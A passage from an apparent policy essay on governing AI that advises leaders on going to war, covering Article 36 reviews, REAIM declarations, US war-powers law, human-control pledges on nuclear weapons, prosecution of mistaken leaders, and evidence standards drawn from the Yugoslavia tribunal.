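A system that estimates the chance of war would probably fall outside that line, and an Article 36 review would be a poor check on it anyway. Reviewers consider whether international law would prohibit using a weapon in some or all circumstances. Estimating the chance of an attack is always legal, but whether a strike is legal depends on the facts that day. The treaty also sets no minimum standard of performance. If a system recognises lawful targets 80% of the time in a test, the reviewers must decide for themselves whether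 that is enough.

*Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) argues that the split between rules for starting wars and rules for fighting them neglects what states do in peacetime, when developers build legal interpretations into software. For example, a developer might make a warning screen turn red and display "imminent attack" when the estimated chance of an attack reaches 70%. This choice is a legal judgement, and the minister may not know that anyone made it. Defence ministries could have their lawyers examine such choices without waiting for agreement on Article 36.

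### What governments have agreed about military AI

Governments have adopted several statements on military AI since 2023, but none is binding and none is mainly about going to war. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy followed the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. Erskine and Miller count 51 signatories and criticise the declaration for treating military AI as a matter of weapons and international law as a matter of humanitarian law, which governs only how wars are fought.

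This slightly overstates the gap. The declaration calls for compliance with international law, "in particular" humanitarian law, and that wording doesn't exclude the Charter. Müller and colleagues more accurately criticize both this declaration and the next summit's document for not distinguishing between AI that helps to start a war and AI used within one. The distinction matters in practice because the declaration also calls for testing and for training against automation bias, and an army can do both with targeting software far more easily than a cabinet can with a forecast of invasion.

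The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, came closer to addressing the decision to go to war. Its Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported, warns of miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and it mentions the UN Charter. Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration. The United States, which had supported the Blueprint, did not endorse it, and neither did China.

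In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Erskine's policy report was one of the submissions. The secretary-general's report followed in June 2025, and later that year the Assembly arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. The discussions let states raise AI-assisted decisions about war but gave them no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

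Erskine and Miller suggest several reasons for the slow progress. Software that advises a minister seems harmless compared with a missile, it often has civilian uses, and governments are reluctant to let outsiders regulate their secret deliberations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### American rules

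American law divides war powers between Congress, which can declare war, and the president, who commands the armed forces. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. The president's report has to explain why force was necessary. It doesn't have to mention that an AI system produced the warning or include the views of analysts who disagreed with it. Congress could add both requirements without limiting how the military uses AI.

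The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but it covers weapons, not briefings, which makes contracts important. When the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic accept "all lawful purposes", it was relying on a body of law with almost no rules on AI advice about war. On 26 March 2026, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to Bechrakis (2026) in *Code of War*, though the department went on replacing Claude. In Erskine's report, Deeks suggests also using contracts to give defence departments a clear view of a system's data, training and limitations. She mentions the "Five AIs Act", a bill in Congress, and suggests that the United States and its closest intelligence allies test how their systems behave together, both as partners and as opponents.

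### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the one area where governments have made firm promises about AI and the decision to use force. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to "maintain human control" of nuclear decisions. Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024, and the Blueprint for Action included it. Congress has also made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement that people act before a president's nuclear order takes effect.

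None of these promises is a treaty, and Russia joined none of them. The first version of the 2023 Political Declaration included a nuclear pledge, but the United States removed it before other countries signed. The United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems that the General Assembly adopted in late 2025.

The pledges also differ in wording. American planning guidance from 2024 keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. "Informing" could cover the warning and analysis that come before the decision, but the guidance doesn't specify how much of that work people must do themselves.

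Suppose a warning system raises one serious false alarm in every 1,000 crises. An officer who can check separate radar data catches 95% of them, so a false alarm reaches the president as a confirmed attack in one of every 20,000 crises. An officer who sees only the system's assessment catches 10%, so this happens in about one of every 1,100. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but false alarms reach the president about 18 times as often under the second.

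A human decision guarantees that someone has the authority to refuse and that someone is responsible afterwards. But the person deciding may not understand the evidence, and all of it may have passed through the same software. A better pledge would also require an independent source of evidence.

The promises also cover only nuclear weapons. Benjamin Zala warns in Erskine's report that conventional precision missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons increasingly affect nuclear stability. A state could keep its nuclear weapons under strict human control and still start a nuclear war by letting software direct a conventional strike on an enemy's nuclear launchers. Zala therefore wants risk assessments to cover these weapons as well as early-warning intelligence, including intelligence from non-nuclear allies. A mistaken warning from Estonia, for example, could reach an American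 president.

### Can anyone prosecute a mistaken leader?

A state that breaks the UN Charter's ban on force owes reparations, but it may never pay them if it is neither defeated nor brought before a court. Criminal law applies to individuals, and the crime of aggression covers leaders who plan or start a war in manifest violation of the Charter. The International Criminal Court can't try citizens of countries that haven't joined it, including the United States, Russia and Israel, for this crime unless the Security Council refers the case. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the leader knew the facts that made the war illegal, so a leader who sincerely believed a false warning would have a strong defence.

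War crimes law is better developed. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, examine targeting software used in Gaza and reject strict liability, under which a person is guilty regardless of what they knew or intended. They want courts to adapt command responsibility, which holds commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. But the doctrine applies only when a subordinate commits a crime. An analyst who passes on a bad forecast has not committed one, so command responsibility would rarely apply to a president who went to war because of that forecast.

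Even outside criminal courts, a parliament or an inquiry could still use the idea that a leader should have known to judge whether ministers asked obvious questions. Erskine wants governments to state explicitly that political and military leaders remain responsible for the decision, whatever the software recommends. She also wants designers to avoid making the software seem human, so that leaders are less likely to treat it as someone who can share the blame.

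### Evidence and standards

An inquiry would still have to establish what happened. Sarah Logan points out that officials leave minutes and memos, while an AI model leaves no readable record of how it reached a conclusion. As Erskine and Miller explain, she looks at international criminal courts rather than trying to make the model transparent. Those courts have to assign responsibility for events that nobody can observe again.

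Her main example is the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose judges had to assess DNA tests and satellite images without being experts in either. She draws three lessons from its cases:

- **Corroboration.** In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, shell casings, tissue residues and the contents of mass graves supported what survivors of the Srebrenica massacres had described.
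- **Contestability.** In the Popović case, defence experts attacked the DNA analysis and the qualifications of the scientists behind it. The judges decided that the analysis had survived the challenge and was more convincing as a result.
- **Authentication.** The United States supplied satellite images of disturbed earth but refused to let the court discuss how it had made them. The judges admitted them anyway, because they trusted the source.

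An inquiry into a mistaken strike over Estonia could use all three. It could look beyond the satellite pass for evidence of an attack, let opposing experts dispute the forecast, and trace who had handled the data and the model. Logan also suggests using challenges before a decision, for example by having competing systems produce alternative conclusions.

Her comparison has limits. Investigators could dig where the images showed disturbed earth, and DNA matching has a measurable error rate, but nobody can check in these ways whether an attack would have happened. A court also has independent judges and a defence with every reason to find mistakes, both of which a government reviewing its own war may lack.

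Osoba focuses on the period before the decision, proposing a minimum governance standard for military organisations that use AI, adapted from practice in private companies. He hopes it would create a culture of accountability in which staff combine technical knowledge with the judgement to apply disputed ideas such as fairness or responsibility. Like Logan, he doubts that technical explanations of a model will settle who is accountable. His proposal is easier to start with because a ministry can adopt it without a court or a treaty. But companies also answer to regulators, customers and people who sue them. Without similar pressure, a ministry could complete all the required paperwork and still ignore the warnings in it.

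The proposals work better together. A standard could require staff to keep the logs, saved models and dissenting views that an inquiry like Logan's would need. The prospect of an inquiry would give staff a reason to keep those records properly, since hostile experts might read them.

### The limits of secrecy

Secrecy weakens both proposals. Experts can't challenge a forecast they aren't allowed to see, and outsiders can't tell whether a ministry follows its own standard. Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since publishing the evidence for a warning could reveal which Russian communications NATO can read. But classification can also hide an embarrassing mistake, and the public may wait a long time for answers, as with the Pentagon's unpublished findings on Minab. Companies add to the secrecy by treating their models and training data as trade secrets.

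The Yugoslavia tribunal set a troubling precedent when its judges accepted satellite images partly because they trusted the American government, which was not on trial. If a government starts a war on its own software's recommendation, investigators can't accept the software's output merely because that government vouches for it.

Judges or legislators with security clearance could examine the records in private, with independent technical experts and a lawyer assigned to argue against the government's account. To stop officials from secretly altering a log later, the ministry could publish the log's cryptographic hash on the day of the decision. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. It wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but investigators could use it years later to check that they had the original. They would still have to rely on someone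 inside the government to tell them if a log was missing.
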